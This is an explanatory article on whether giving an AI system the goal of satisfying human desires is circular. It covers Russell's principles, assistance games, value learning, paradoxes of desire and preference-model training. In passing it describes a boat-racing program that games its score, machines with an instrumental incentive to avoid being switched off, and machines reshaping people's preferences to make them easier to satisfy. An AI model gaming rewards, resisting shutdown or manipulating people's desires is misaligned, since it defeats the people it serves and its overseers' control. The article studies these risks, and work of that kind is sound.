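# Circularity in defining an AI system's goal as whatever humans desire

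## The proposal and the ways it could be circular

One proposal for making artificial intelligence (AI) safe is to build a system whose only goal is to fulfil human desires. The computer scientist Stuart Russell worked out a detailed version in *Human Compatible* (2019). The system has to find out what people want and bring it about, rather than pursue a specific task set by its designers, such as curing a disease or winning a game. Unlike most goals, which name a state of the world, this one refers to the aims of human beings and takes all its content from them. It can seem circular because people's desires are supposed to determine what the system aims at, but some of those desires concern the system itself, and the system may also change people's desires while serving them.

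### Desires, preferences and goals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes desiring as being in a particular state of mind. Philosophers have counted very different things as desires, such as wanting water, preferring mangoes to peaches, and having world conquest as one's goal, and they disagree about what these have in common. *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) describes two dominant views, one that a desire is a state that moves a person to act and the other that it is a positive evaluation of something.

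The question of circularity can be examined using a thinner definition of desire that leaves this dispute open. A desire is a state of a person directed at something being the case, and it is satisfied when that thing is the case. If Ana wants rain on her garden, rain there satisfies her desire, even if she is abroad and never hears of it. Satisfaction in this sense is not a feeling, so if a neighbour falsely tells Ana that it rained, she may be content, but her desire remains unsatisfied.

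Philosophers often contrast desire with belief by "direction of fit". PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* explains that a belief's function is to represent the world as it is, while a desire's function is to get the world to fit the mind. If Ana believes that it is raining when the sky is clear, her belief is mistaken. If she wants rain when the sky is clear, the weather doesn't match her desire, but the desire isn't mistaken. This picture is only a common starting point, since Lauria and Deonna count it among the dogmas that they ask readers to reconsider.

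A preference is a desire for one outcome over another. Ana may want both rain for the garden and sunshine for a picnic on the same afternoon, but prefer the rain. A system that has to act needs preferences, because a list of desires doesn't settle what to do when two of them conflict. The two notions are closely related, since to desire rain is roughly to prefer rain to no rain, other things being equal.

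For systems, the usual word is "goal". A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues as a means to something else. Bostrom (2012) remarks in *The Superintelligent Will* that filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for most people, because it averts trouble that would get in the way of things they care about. His deliberately absurd examples of possible final goals for a machine include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, intelligence alone will not lead a machine to a decent goal, so somebody has to give it one.

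Engineers often specify an AI system's goal with a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, which the system is built to make as large as possible. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, the system tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, retells the case of a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by maximising its score. The program earned a high score by driving in circles and never finished the race.

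### Why point at desires

King Midas made the same mistake as the designers of that reward function. He wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and "everything" included his food and his daughter. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem* describes a modern counterpart, a household robot that is asked for a tasty, high-protein dinner when there is no meat in the house and cooks the cat. Its instructions covered nutritional value but not sentimental value, which no owner would have thought to mention.

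Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, thinks it is hopeless to fix the problem by writing a longer list, with the cat on it, except in laboratories and artificial settings such as a Go board. People have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly for the real world. He illustrates this with stories about genies, in which the third wish is always to undo the first two. A gap in the list does little harm while machines are weak, since someone can switch the machine off and correct it. This may not work with a more capable machine, because a machine can't reach its objective while it is switched off, so staying on becomes an instrumental goal under almost any objective, including a faulty one.

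The proposal defines the AI's goal by pointing to human objectives instead of listing them. Someone who says "give her what she wrote on the card" has picked out a definite gift without knowing what it is. Similarly, a goal can refer to human objectives, which Russell describes as "in us, and not in the machines", without spelling them out. The goal still covers things the designers forgot to mention, such as a pet cat, as long as people care about them.

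### Russell's three principles

Russell's *Human Compatible* proposes three principles. The first is that the machine's "only objective" is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. The second is that the machine starts out unsure what people prefer, and the third is that it learns this ultimately from how people behave. He offers the principles as a guide for researchers and developers, not as laws for a machine to follow. In slides for a conference talk, Russell (2017) had written "human values" instead of "human preferences". He uses "preferences" in the book because, in ordinary speech, values are what people use to settle moral dilemmas, and he did not want readers to think that he meant to install a moral code. By preferences he meant whatever people would rather have, whether trivial or important.

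Russell takes the word "only" in the first principle literally. The machine is to attach no intrinsic value to its own well-being or even its own existence. It may protect itself, but only because people would lose its services, dislike paying for repairs, or find a damaged robot distressing to look at. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell contrasted this with the third of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which orders a robot to preserve itself. He thinks that law is unnecessary because the first principle already covers every good reason for a robot to stay in working order. Animals likewise count to the extent that people care about them, and Russell finds it hard to defend building machines that give animals more weight than humans do.

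An objective this narrow needs a broad notion of preference. Russell asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing a possible future life in enough detail to amount to a virtual experience. A preference is the answer the viewer would give if asked which life she would rather have. Preferences cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, and each person has her own, since the machine is not supposed to adopt one ideal set for everybody.

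This breadth can also make the definition circular. A whole future life includes the machine's conduct, other people's wishes and what the viewer will later want, and she may have preferences about all of these. Russell relies on such preferences when critics object that his machines would make people helpless. He answers in the interview that people do not want to become feeble and dependent, so a properly designed machine would sometimes decline to tie their shoelaces. But a preference about how much the machine should do to satisfy one's preferences is a preference about the machine's own task.

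Russell's second principle, that the machine is uncertain about what people prefer, is meant to help people keep control of it. A machine is uncertain in his sense when it gives some probability to each of several accounts of their preferences. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that Ana wants her hedge removed, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 30 per cent chance that she treasures it, so that removal would be worth −40. Removing it is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 on average, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the machine can learn nothing more, it might as well use the average and leave the hedge standing. If it can ask her first and she answers truthfully, it removes the hedge only if she says yes, and the expected value rises to 0.7 × 10 = 7. Russell makes the general point in his 2022 essay that uncertainty about the objective reduces to a fixed, averaged objective only when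 no further evidence is available.

A machine with a fixed objective has no reason to use Ana's answers this way. If its designers set the value of removing the hedge at 10, her shouting "Stop!" is no evidence against the plan. A machine that is uncertain about what she wants can treat the shout as information, and can even infer from her reaching for the off switch that it was probably about to do something she did not want. Russell concludes that such a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off. He and his colleagues derive this result in models called assistance games, where the machine must serve preferences that only the human knows.

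The third principle has two purposes. One is practical, since a machine that knew nothing about human preferences would be useless. The other, which bears directly on circularity, is to connect the word "preference" to the world. Preferences are not in the machine, and it cannot observe them, so Russell connects them to choices. He writes that it would probably be meaningless to say a preference exists if it made no difference to any choice the person makes or ever would make.

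Russell concedes that the notion of a preference is an idealisation. Nobody is born with an adult's preferences, so they must change, but he sets this difficulty aside at first to state the principles. He also allows that a machine may have to treat people differently if they actively prefer the suffering of others. Gabriel goes further on this second point and doubts that the preferences people reveal in their behaviour have any authority. People choose things that harm them, and people who have had little may come to want little. He distinguishes several other things a designer could align a machine with, including a person's intentions, informed preferences and interests. A goal that "points at human desire" could refer to more than one of these, and they do not all raise the same worry about circularity.

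### Harmless and vicious circles

A definition is circular when the thing to be defined turns up again in the words that define it. That alone is no fault. The factorial of a whole number n, written n!, is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n, and mathematicians often define it in two lines:

0! = 1

n! = n × (n − 1)! for every whole number n above 0

The second line defines one factorial in terms of another, but the definition is still usable. For example, 3! is 3 × 2!, which is 3 × 2 × 1!, which is 3 × 2 × 1 × 0!. The first line says that 0! is 1, so the answer is 6. The definition works because each step leads to a smaller number, and the steps end at 0!, which is defined without reference to any other factorial.

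Without the first line, the calculation of 3! gets as far as 6 × 0! and stops, because nothing gives the value of 0!. The remaining line contains no contradiction, but too many different values of 0! fit it. If 0! is 5, then 3! is 30, and if 0! is 0, every factorial is 0. A circle of this sort is vicious, meaning that the definition depends on itself in a way that leaves what it defines undetermined.

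Desires can behave in the same way. If Ben wants whatever Ana wants for dinner, and Ana wants soup, then Ben wants soup. But if Ana also wants only whatever Ben wants, soup and fish fit both desires equally well, so their desires don't determine which to have.

Circularity can occur in causes or evidence as well as in definitions. A room's temperature controls a thermostat, which controls the heating, which changes the temperature. These causes are circular, but anyone can define temperature without mentioning thermostats. Evidence is circular when a detective trusts a witness because her story fits the suspect, and suspects that man because of her story. Showing that a goal has a sound definition does not remove either kind of circularity.

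### Six questions about the goal

1. Does the goal refer to anything? The system aims at whatever people desire. Suppose that Ana's only desire is that the system achieve its aim: what is it then supposed to do for her, and how many ordinary desires are partly like hers?

2. Can anyone identify a desire without assuming it? A man who walks past a bakery may dislike bread, or may believe that the shop is closed. If an observer, or a preference model (a program trained on human choices to predict which of two things people prefer), needs a prior view of what he wants in order to read his behaviour, the behaviour may only hand that view back.

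3. Is the aim the satisfied desire or its object? When Ana wants roses, fulfilling her desire may mean that there are roses, because she wants them, or it may mean that she is in the combined state of wanting something and having it. A system with the second aim might do as well by giving her a new desire that is easier to meet.

4. What if the system changes the desire? Russell himself warns that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. The desires would then set the goal while the pursuit of the goal set the desires.

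5. Does "ideal" desire presuppose the good? To avoid serving mistaken desires, a designer may turn to idealised ones, those a person would have with full information and clear reasoning. As Gabriel points out, this means applying a corrective filter to the preferences that people show, and it is unclear whether anyone can choose the filter without first deciding what is worth wanting.

6. Do desires exist before their pursuit? Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* describes the scheme as starting from a human who has preferences about the future and acts roughly in accordance with them. A woman who takes up the cello may have no settled idea of what she wants from it until she has played for some years, and a system that set out to serve her desire on the first day might find no finished desire there.

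## Pointing at human desires instead of listing them

A designer can give a machine a goal by pointing to a description that the machine has not read. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) illustrates this with a sealed envelope. Someone writes down a set of values, seals the paper in an envelope, and gives a machine the final goal of realising whatever values the paper describes. The machine doesn't know what the paper says, but it can guess from what it learns about the writer. It might first think that she probably wrote about health and later find reasons to think that she wrote about music. Bostrom's point is that the machine's goal stays the same throughout, and only its beliefs about the goal change. In *Machines learning values* (2020), Steve Petersen observes that such a machine would have little incentive to harm people while it was still guessing, since it would think it fairly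 probable that the hidden values forbid doing so.

This works because the envelope contains some writing that doesn't depend on the machine. If the paper said only "Realise the values described in this envelope", the machine could understand every word and still have nothing to do. If it said "Do whatever the machine decides to do", anything the machine did would comply. Human desires are harder to find out than what is written on a sheet of paper, but they have to meet the same condition. The words "what Ana wants" give a machine a goal only if Ana wants something that doesn't just refer back to the machine.

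### Two ways of wanting what someone wants

Suppose Ana wants soup for dinner and a kitchen robot is supposed to want what Ana wants. Philosophers distinguish two readings of this goal. On the *de re* ("about the thing") reading, the robot aims at soup, the particular thing Ana wants. On the *de dicto* ("about what is said") reading, the robot aims at whatever fits the description "what Ana wants for dinner".

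Both robots make soup as long as Ana wants soup. But suppose she remembers some fish that won't keep until tomorrow, and now wants that instead. The de re robot keeps making soup, because its goal is soup and her change of mind doesn't change that goal. The de dicto robot starts cooking the fish. The robots would also behave differently if Ana had wanted fish all along and they had misheard her, since only the de dicto robot would have a reason to correct the mistake.

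Russell's proposal needs the de dicto reading, because a machine whose final goal is soup has a fixed objective that Ana's answers can't correct. That reading also avoids the cruder error of copying a desire along with the word "I". Ana would express her desire as "I want to eat soup", and a robot that adopted this sentence would want to eat soup itself.

A description can also specify a time. What "what Ana wants" refers to changes as her desires change, while "what Ana wanted at noon on Monday" always refers to the same thing, even if the machine never finds out what it was. The sealed envelope is like the dated description because nobody can add to the paper afterwards. A machine with a dated goal gains nothing by changing Ana's later wishes, but it will also keep making soup after she remembers the fish and changes her mind.

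### Acting on a goal that is still unknown

A machine has to act before it has finished guessing. Daniel Dewey proposed a rule for this in *Learning What to Value* (2011), and he called a machine that follows it a value learner. The rule uses utility functions, which give each possible course of events a number for how good it is. The machine starts with several candidate utility functions, U₁, U₂ and so on, any of which might be the right one. It then gives each available action A the value

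V(A) = Σ_w P(w | A) × [ Σ_i P(U_i | w) × U_i(w) ]

Here w is a course of events that might follow the action, including everything the machine would observe, and P(w | A) is the probability of w if the machine does A. P(U_i | w) is the probability, given the evidence in w, that U_i is the right utility function. The inner sum averages the candidates' scores for w, weighted by how likely each candidate is to be right. The outer sum averages the results over every possible w, weighted by P(w | A).

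The formula does not define "right". Petersen explains that Bostrom's version of the design assesses the candidate functions against a background "value criterion", such as fitting what is in the envelope. For a machine whose goal is defined by pointing at Ana's desires, the right function is the one that ranks outcomes as Ana does.

*Value learners & wireheading* explains Dewey's rule with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. Suppose that the customer wants it either at home or at work, and the drone doesn't know which. U₁ gives 10 to a delivery at home and 0 to one at work, while U₂ gives 0 to home and 10 to work. If the drone thinks that U₁ has a probability of 0.6 and U₂ a probability of 0.4, then

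V(home) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

V(work) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

and the drone flies to the house.

Suppose the drone can first check, without losing any utility, whether the customer's bicycle is outside her house. If she wants the sandwich at work, the bicycle is missing with probability 0.8, and if she wants it at home, with probability 0.2. The overall probability that the bicycle is missing is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. If it is missing, the probability of U₂ rises to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73, and the drone should go to her workplace. If it is there, the probability of U₁ rises to about 0.86, and the drone should deliver to the house. A drone that looks first delivers to the right place with probability 0.8, so its expected utility is 8, compared with 6 for going straight to the house.

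The drone gets this answer only if it judges each outcome by the probabilities it will have by then, which is why P(U_i | w) is inside the sum over w. *Value learners & wireheading* stresses this feature of Dewey's rule. A drone that used today's probabilities would score any delivery to the workplace at 4 and any delivery to the house at 6, whatever it had seen in the meantime. It would then value looking at 0.44 × 4 + 0.56 × 6 = 5.12, which is less than 6, so it would refuse to look.

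Neither utility function changes during the calculation. The customer wants her sandwich in one place or the other, and the evidence changes only the drone's probabilities.

### Games with a shared score

A customer can also help the drone by showing it what she wants. The standard model of this kind of cooperation between a person and a machine is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by working out someone's reward function from her behaviour.

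In an assistance game, a human and a machine act in the same world, and both affect what happens next. A reward function R(s, a_H, a_M; θ) scores each step, where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_M are the human's and machine's actions, and θ (theta) is a parameter that stands for what the human cares about. The human knows θ, but the machine has only a probability for each of its possible values. Both receive the same score, so the machine can do well only by serving what the human cares about, even though it is uncertain what that is.

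Russell gives a small example in *Human Compatible*. Harriet values a paper clip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Her robot, Robbie, begins by treating every value of θ as equally likely. Harriet goes first and can make two paper clips, two staples, or one of each. Robbie watches and can then make 90 paper clips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so Harriet slightly prefers paper clips. On her own she would make two of them, because 2 × 0.52 = 1.04 is more than the 1 from making one of each. But Robbie would take two paper clips as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52 = 47.84. If she makes one of each, he will make 50 of each, for a total value of 51. So Harriet makes one of each. Two paper clips are the better choice only when 92θ is more than 51, or θ is above about 0.55.

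Harriet's action depends on how Robbie will interpret it, and his interpretation depends on what he expects her to do for each value of θ. This kind of loop arises whenever two people try to understand each other, but θ is not part of it. Harriet's values determine θ, and θ determines a score for every combination of things they might make, including combinations that would result from Robbie misunderstanding her. Harriet and Robbie choose their strategies only after θ and the scores are fixed. Robbie can be wrong about θ because his beliefs and actions play no part in determining it. As long as that holds, the machine's goal is no more circular than the goal of finding out someone's height and making a coat to fit.

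### Can a machine learn a final goal?

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) describes a difficulty in the idea of learning a final goal. Learning is more than changing, since a blow on the head that happened to improve someone's judgement would not have taught her anything. A learner has to correct itself by some standard. For AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, the standard was winning. It learned to value its queen above its knights because games went better when it kept the queen, but it would still give the queen up to win. Suppose a machine revises its final goal because the goal has done badly by some further standard. That standard then seems to have been the machine's real final goal, and the goal it revised only a means. If there was no further standard, the change was arbitrary and the machine learned nothing. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma", after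 the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs can't change a person's goals unless some other goal is already in the background.

If Petersen's puzzle had no solution, pointing at human desires would be circular, because a machine would have to know what is worth wanting before it could learn what Ana wants. Bostrom's envelope example offers one solution. The machine keeps the final goal of realising what the paper in the envelope describes, and its guesses about that are right if they match what is written there. Similarly, the drone needs a prior goal of delivering the sandwich where the customer wants it, but not a prior view about where that is.

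Petersen accepts this as a real way of learning final values and thinks that people do something similar. Scrooge, in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, starts out hoarding money and ends up spreading good cheer. Petersen is content to say either that Scrooge acquired a new final goal or that he always wanted to be happy and found out what happiness involved. When a goal is as vague as happiness, there is no sharp line between finding the means to it and finding out what it is. Petersen draws on specificationism, the view that part of practical reasoning is making vague ends more specific.

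Petersen thinks one way of filling in a vague goal is better than another if it is more coherent, meaning that all of a thinker's beliefs and goals fit together better when none of them is exempt from revision. He compares this to planning the tables at a wedding by giving each pair of guests a number for how well they get on and looking for the arrangement with the highest total. He acknowledges that this looks circular, because a thinker's beliefs can lead her to revise her final goal, while that goal guides what she does and tries to find out. But he thinks this kind of circularity is ordinary. For example, someone who can't reach a bunch of grapes may look for a ladder or stop wanting the grapes, depending on what else she believes and wants.

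As Petersen acknowledges, coherence needs some goals to work on. His earlier paper mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. Even with ordinary human goals, coherence may not single out one answer. Petersen discusses the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. Petersen imagines that Raiffa and his wife gave Harvard 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and gave Columbia 5, 6 and 9. The couple could weight these criteria in different ways and still be perfectly consistent. Harvard wins by 67 to 61 with weights of 5, 3 and 2, but Columbia wins by 69 to 61 with weights of 3, 3 and 4.

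Petersen argues that such cases must have better and worse answers, since people agonise over them. This is weak evidence, because people might agonise just as much if their minds held no answer. A machine with complete knowledge of the Raiffas might find that they had never given research and culture definite weights. The machine may be able to fill some of these gaps by looking at how a person's values depend on each other. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes inferring people's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour, because people hold many of their values as means to further ones. If the Raiffas wanted culture mainly to see friends, the number of their friends in each city would help to set its weight. This method doesn't work for things they want for their own sake.

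Another problem is that a machine could make its picture of Ana's desires fit the world by concluding that she wants whatever is easiest to provide. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, traces the danger to a difference between learning values and learning facts. The values a machine already has can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the process. Armstrong reports a full solution for machines that use probabilities over utility functions, but grants that this design may be too restrictive.

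The sandwich drone shows how probabilities can help. Looking for the bicycle raises the probability of "work" from 0.40 to about 0.73 in 44 per cent of cases and lowers it to about 0.14 in the other 56 per cent. The average is still 0.40, so the drone can't use the check to push its beliefs towards whichever delivery is shorter. This protection depends on there being a fact about what the customer wants, for which the bicycle is evidence. The protection is weaker when that fact is incomplete, which is the case Petersen's coherence is meant to handle.

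### When the person defers to the machine

Suppose Ana now wants only what the machine judges best for her, while the machine judges that whatever she wants is best. They have the same problem Ana and Ben had earlier, when each wanted only what the other wanted for dinner.

Most deference does not have this problem. If Ana asks a waiter to choose for her, she wants a dinner she will enjoy and trusts the waiter to know the menu. If she takes whichever medicine the machine recommends, she wants to be healthy and treats the recommendation as evidence. In both cases she defers because of a grounded desire, one whose content she could state without mentioning the satisfaction of further desires that refer back to it. Ben's wish to have whatever Ana wants for dinner is also grounded if Ana wants soup. The problem arises when Ana wants the machine's approval itself and there is nothing further that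 she trusts it to know.

The mixed cases can be described with two equations. For any option, let u_H be its value to the human and u_M the value that the machine gives it. Let x be what the option is worth to her apart from the machine's verdict, and let a be the weight that she gives to the verdict. Then

u_H = x + a·u_M

u_M = u_H

The second equation says that the machine has no preferences of its own. Substituting it into the first gives u_H = x + a·u_H, and therefore

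(1 − a)·u_H = x

If a is at least 0 but below 1, each option has exactly one value, x / (1 − a). Suppose x is 6 and a is 0.5. Ana gives the option 6 on her own account, plus half of the machine's 6, plus half of that, and so on. The sum 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … approaches 12. The definition refers to itself but still determines each option's value, as the definition of the factorial did. If a is the same for every option, the machine can ignore a and rank the options by x alone, because deference multiplies all the values by the same amount.

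Comparisons become more sensitive to error if Ana defers more about some things than others. Suppose she defers heavily about holidays, with a at 0.9, and not at all about dinner. A holiday for which x is 1 then has a value of 10 and outweighs a dinner for which x is 6. An error of 0.1 in the machine's estimate of x would change the holiday's value by 1. The closer she comes to deferring completely, the more the result depends on measuring her remaining faint preferences accurately.

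If a is 1 and x is 0, the equation becomes 0 × u_H = 0, which is true for any u_H, so Ana and the machine could consistently agree on any value. In the terms of the assistance game, there is no θ for the machine to learn. Watching Ana or asking her questions would not help a value learner, because each of its candidate utility functions would correctly describe what she wants as soon as the machine adopted it. The machine's probabilities would not change, so it would act on the ones its designers gave it at the start.

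If a is 1 and x is not 0, no value fits. If x is 6, for example, Ana values the option 6 points more than the machine does, but the machine values it as much as she does. If they took turns revising their figures, the figures would climb from 6 to 12 to 18 and never stop. A designer could cap the scale at 100, but then 100 would be the solution for every option with a positive x, whether x was 6 or 60, so the cap would erase the only preferences that were Ana's own.

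Economists met the same equations when they studied people who care about each other's happiness. *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* poses a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other. Suppose that Romeo's happiness R is the enjoyment s_R that he gets from his own spaghetti plus a times Juliet's happiness J, and that hers is s_J plus b times his. Then

R = s_R + a·J

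J = s_J + b·R

(1 − ab)·R = s_R + a·s_J

If each person gets 6 units of happiness from the spaghetti and gives the other's happiness a weight of 0.5, each has a total happiness of 12. Although each person's happiness depends on the other's, both have definite values as long as neither weight is negative and the product of the weights is below 1.

Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, asks when interdependent utilities determine a unique utility for each person from the way goods are shared out. He shows that the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices applies to the well-behaved systems. Roughly, in such a system each person's own term outweighs the terms for other people, given suitable units for each person's utility. The machine is an extreme case of a benevolent partner, because b is 1 and it has no spaghetti of its own. Everything then has to come from Ana, so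 her deference must stay below 1.

### The desire to be badly off

Even one person's desires can produce equations with no solution. Heathwood's *The Problem of Defective Desires* summarises the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare as the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are satisfied. The theory can contradict itself when someone wants his life to go badly, because a bad life would satisfy that desire and so count towards his life going well.

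In *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, Bradley (2007) imagines a man called Epimenides who has only two desires. He wants an apple, with intensity 5, and doesn't get it, which counts as −5. He also wants his life to go badly, with intensity 10. If this second desire is satisfied, his total is −5 + 10 = 5, so his life goes well and the desire isn't satisfied. If it isn't satisfied, his total is −5 − 10 = −15, so his life goes badly and the desire is satisfied.

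A machine that scored outcomes by adding up satisfied desires would face the same contradiction if it gave him the apple. The apple would count as +5, so his total would be 15 if he got his second wish and −5 if he didn't. Neither giving him the apple nor withholding it has a score, so the machine could not compare them.

One reply is that nobody can have such a desire. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, sets out the best case for this reply but does not accept it. On one account, to want something is to be disposed to bring about some possible situations rather than others, and there may be no consistent way to sort situations into those in which Epimenides gets his wish and those in which he doesn't. He would then want something else instead, such as the frustration of his other desires. Skow finds this strained if we imagine Epimenides in a bar, full of self-loathing,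 understanding the concept of welfare and saying that he wants his own to be negative. The reply is even more strained with two people. If A's only desire is that B be well off, and B's only desire is that A be badly off, the same contradiction follows, yet neither desire looks impossible.

Another reply is to count only desires about things other than desires. Bradley objects that a smoker may want to be rid of her desire to smoke, and if she succeeds, a desire-satisfaction theorist should surely say that her life has gone better. Excluding only desires about one's whole life doesn't help either. Bradley imagines someone who lives for two days, with a single desire on each. On Tuesday he wants Wednesday to go badly, and on Wednesday he wants Tuesday to have gone well. Neither desire is about his whole life, but together they produce the paradox.

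Heathwood defends the theory by arguing that everyone has this problem. In a passage that Bradley quotes, Heathwood describes a person who wants, with an intensity of 10, that his balance of satisfied over frustrated desires be negative, and who has 6 units of frustration from other sources. This produces the same contradiction without involving any theory of welfare. Bradley objects that this defence doesn't work for every theory of welfare that faces a similar paradox. Heathwood's version is still more troubling for a machine that adds up satisfied desires, because the machine will face it even if its designers have no view about what makes a life go well.

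Skow's own solution is to let desires be satisfied to a degree, from −1 for complete frustration to 1 for complete satisfaction. In his example, a man's other desires add up to −6, and he wants with an intensity of 10 to be badly off. If this wish is satisfied to degree r, his welfare W is −6 + 10r. Suppose the wish is completely satisfied when W is −10, completely frustrated when W is 10, and changes evenly in between, so that r = −W / 10. Then W = −6 − W, which gives W = −3 and r = 0.3. He is somewhat badly off, and his wish is satisfied to a small degree. The solution is less convincing if he only wants his welfare to be below zero and doesn't care how far below, because a welfare of −3 would then seem to satisfy his wish completely. Allowing degrees also doesn't solve the problem of Ana's complete deference when x is 0, because too many values fit in that case.

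A designer could avoid these cases without knowing the true theory of welfare by telling the machine to count only grounded desires. That rule is less drastic than the one Bradley rejects. It keeps the smoker's wish, because her desire to smoke doesn't refer back to her desire to be rid of it, and it drops the wish of Epimenides and the pair of desires about Tuesday and Wednesday. But it also drops Romeo's wish for Juliet to be happy and hers for him, although their equations have a good solution. A machine that ignored all such desires would overlook much of what people care about in their families and friends. Bergstrom's question suggests a better test, which is to keep desires that refer to each other whenever the whole system gives each outcome exactly one value. Ana's deference passes this test when a is 0.9 and fails when a is 1.

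## Inferring desires from choices

Even if Ana's desires give every outcome exactly one value, a machine can't observe those values and has to infer them from what she says and does. Developers of language models, the AI systems that produce text, make such inferences with preference models, which they train on people's choices between pairs of answers.

### How a preference model learns

A developer collects two answers to the same prompt, such as a request for a soup recipe. A person, called a rater, reads both and picks the better one. Each choice gives the developer a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that people often find it far easier to state a preference than to give each answer a calibrated score.

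The preference model is a program that produces the scores instead. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If A scores 1 point more than B, it is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73 per cent. A gap of 2 points gives 88 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent.

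The developer knows the choices and wants the scores, so training runs the formula backwards. It adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising a loss. For a single choice the loss is

loss = −ln P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

Suppose 100 raters compare A with B and 73 choose A. If the model gives both answers the same score, the average loss is 0.69. If it scores A 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 for each rater who chose A and 1.31 for each who chose B, which averages 0.58. With a gap of 2 points, the average rises to 0.67, because the loss for each of the 27 raters who chose B is now 2.13. Training therefore produces a gap of about 1. Only the gap matters, since adding 5 points to every answer's score doesn't change the probabilities.

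The developer can then use the scores to train a language model. The language model writes answers, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, because the scores are less reliable for answers unlike the ones raters saw. According to Pukdee and colleagues, it remains a problem that a language model can achieve high scores without getting better at its task.

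Direct preference optimisation skips the separate preference model. It relies on a fact about the training just described. Let β be the strength of the penalty, π₀(A) the probability that the original language model gives to answer A, and π(A) the probability that the trained one gives to it. If training finds the best possible balance between score and penalty, then

r(A) = β × ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) + c

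where c is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Since c cancels out when one score is subtracted from another, the developer can put these expressions into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model on the raters' choices directly. For example, if β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the implied gap is 0.5 × (ln 2 − ln ½), or 0.69, which corresponds to raters choosing A 67 per cent of the time. The method needs no separate scoring program, but it makes the same assumption about how scores lead to choices.

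That assumption can be false. If 73 per cent of raters choose A over B and 73 per cent choose B over C, the score gaps add up to 2, so the formula predicts that 88 per cent will choose A over C. If 73 per cent choose C over A instead, no scores can fit all three results, because the gaps around a loop have to add up to zero. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the closest fit, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If all three pairs appear equally often, the closest fit gives A, B and C the same score, as if raters had no preference. If nearly all the data compare A with B, the closest fit ranks A first, C second and B last, although 73 per cent of raters chose B over C. In that case, the ranking depends partly on which questions the developer chose to ask.

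### Defining preference by choice

Economists tried to infer preferences from choices long before language models existed. According to the encyclopedia article *Revealed Preference*, the economist Paul Samuelson wanted to derive the laws of demand from prices and purchases, since an observer can see what a shopper buys but not what she prefers. If Ana buys soup when she could have afforded fish, her choice "reveals" a preference for soup.

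*Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) criticised this approach. If choosing x over y is all it takes to prefer x, and a person's utility is just a number representing her preferences, then anyone who chooses consistently will appear to maximise her own utility, whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. Sen complained that such a theory explains behaviour by preferences and defines preferences only by behaviour. For example, it explains Ana's purchase of soup by her preference for soup, but infers that preference from the purchase.

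Sen agreed with Samuelson that the theory still has some content, because it requires choices to be consistent, and they might not be. If Ana buys soup and rejects fish on Monday, then does the opposite on Tuesday, no single ranking fits both choices. But Sen thought this was hard to test. People like variety, so choosing fish the day after soup need not be inconsistent, and over a longer period their tastes may change. He expected a poll of economists to find some who thought the theory unfalsifiable, some who thought it falsifiable but not yet falsified, and some who thought it plainly false.

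The test also depends on how the observer describes the options. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* discusses Sen's example of a polite guest who takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. Her preference reverses if the options are described as "an apple" and "nothing", but she is consistent if one of them is described as "taking the last apple". An observer who doesn't know that she cares about manners has no reason to use the second description.

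*Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* denies that there is a vicious circle here. On this view, human action is by its nature motivated by desires, so an observer can know in advance that some desire motivated an action and then work out from the action which desire it was. Desires may motivate all human action, but knowing this does little to help the observer identify the particular desire. Ana's purchase shows that she wanted something, which might have been soup, a chat with the shopkeeper, or a way to use up her coins.

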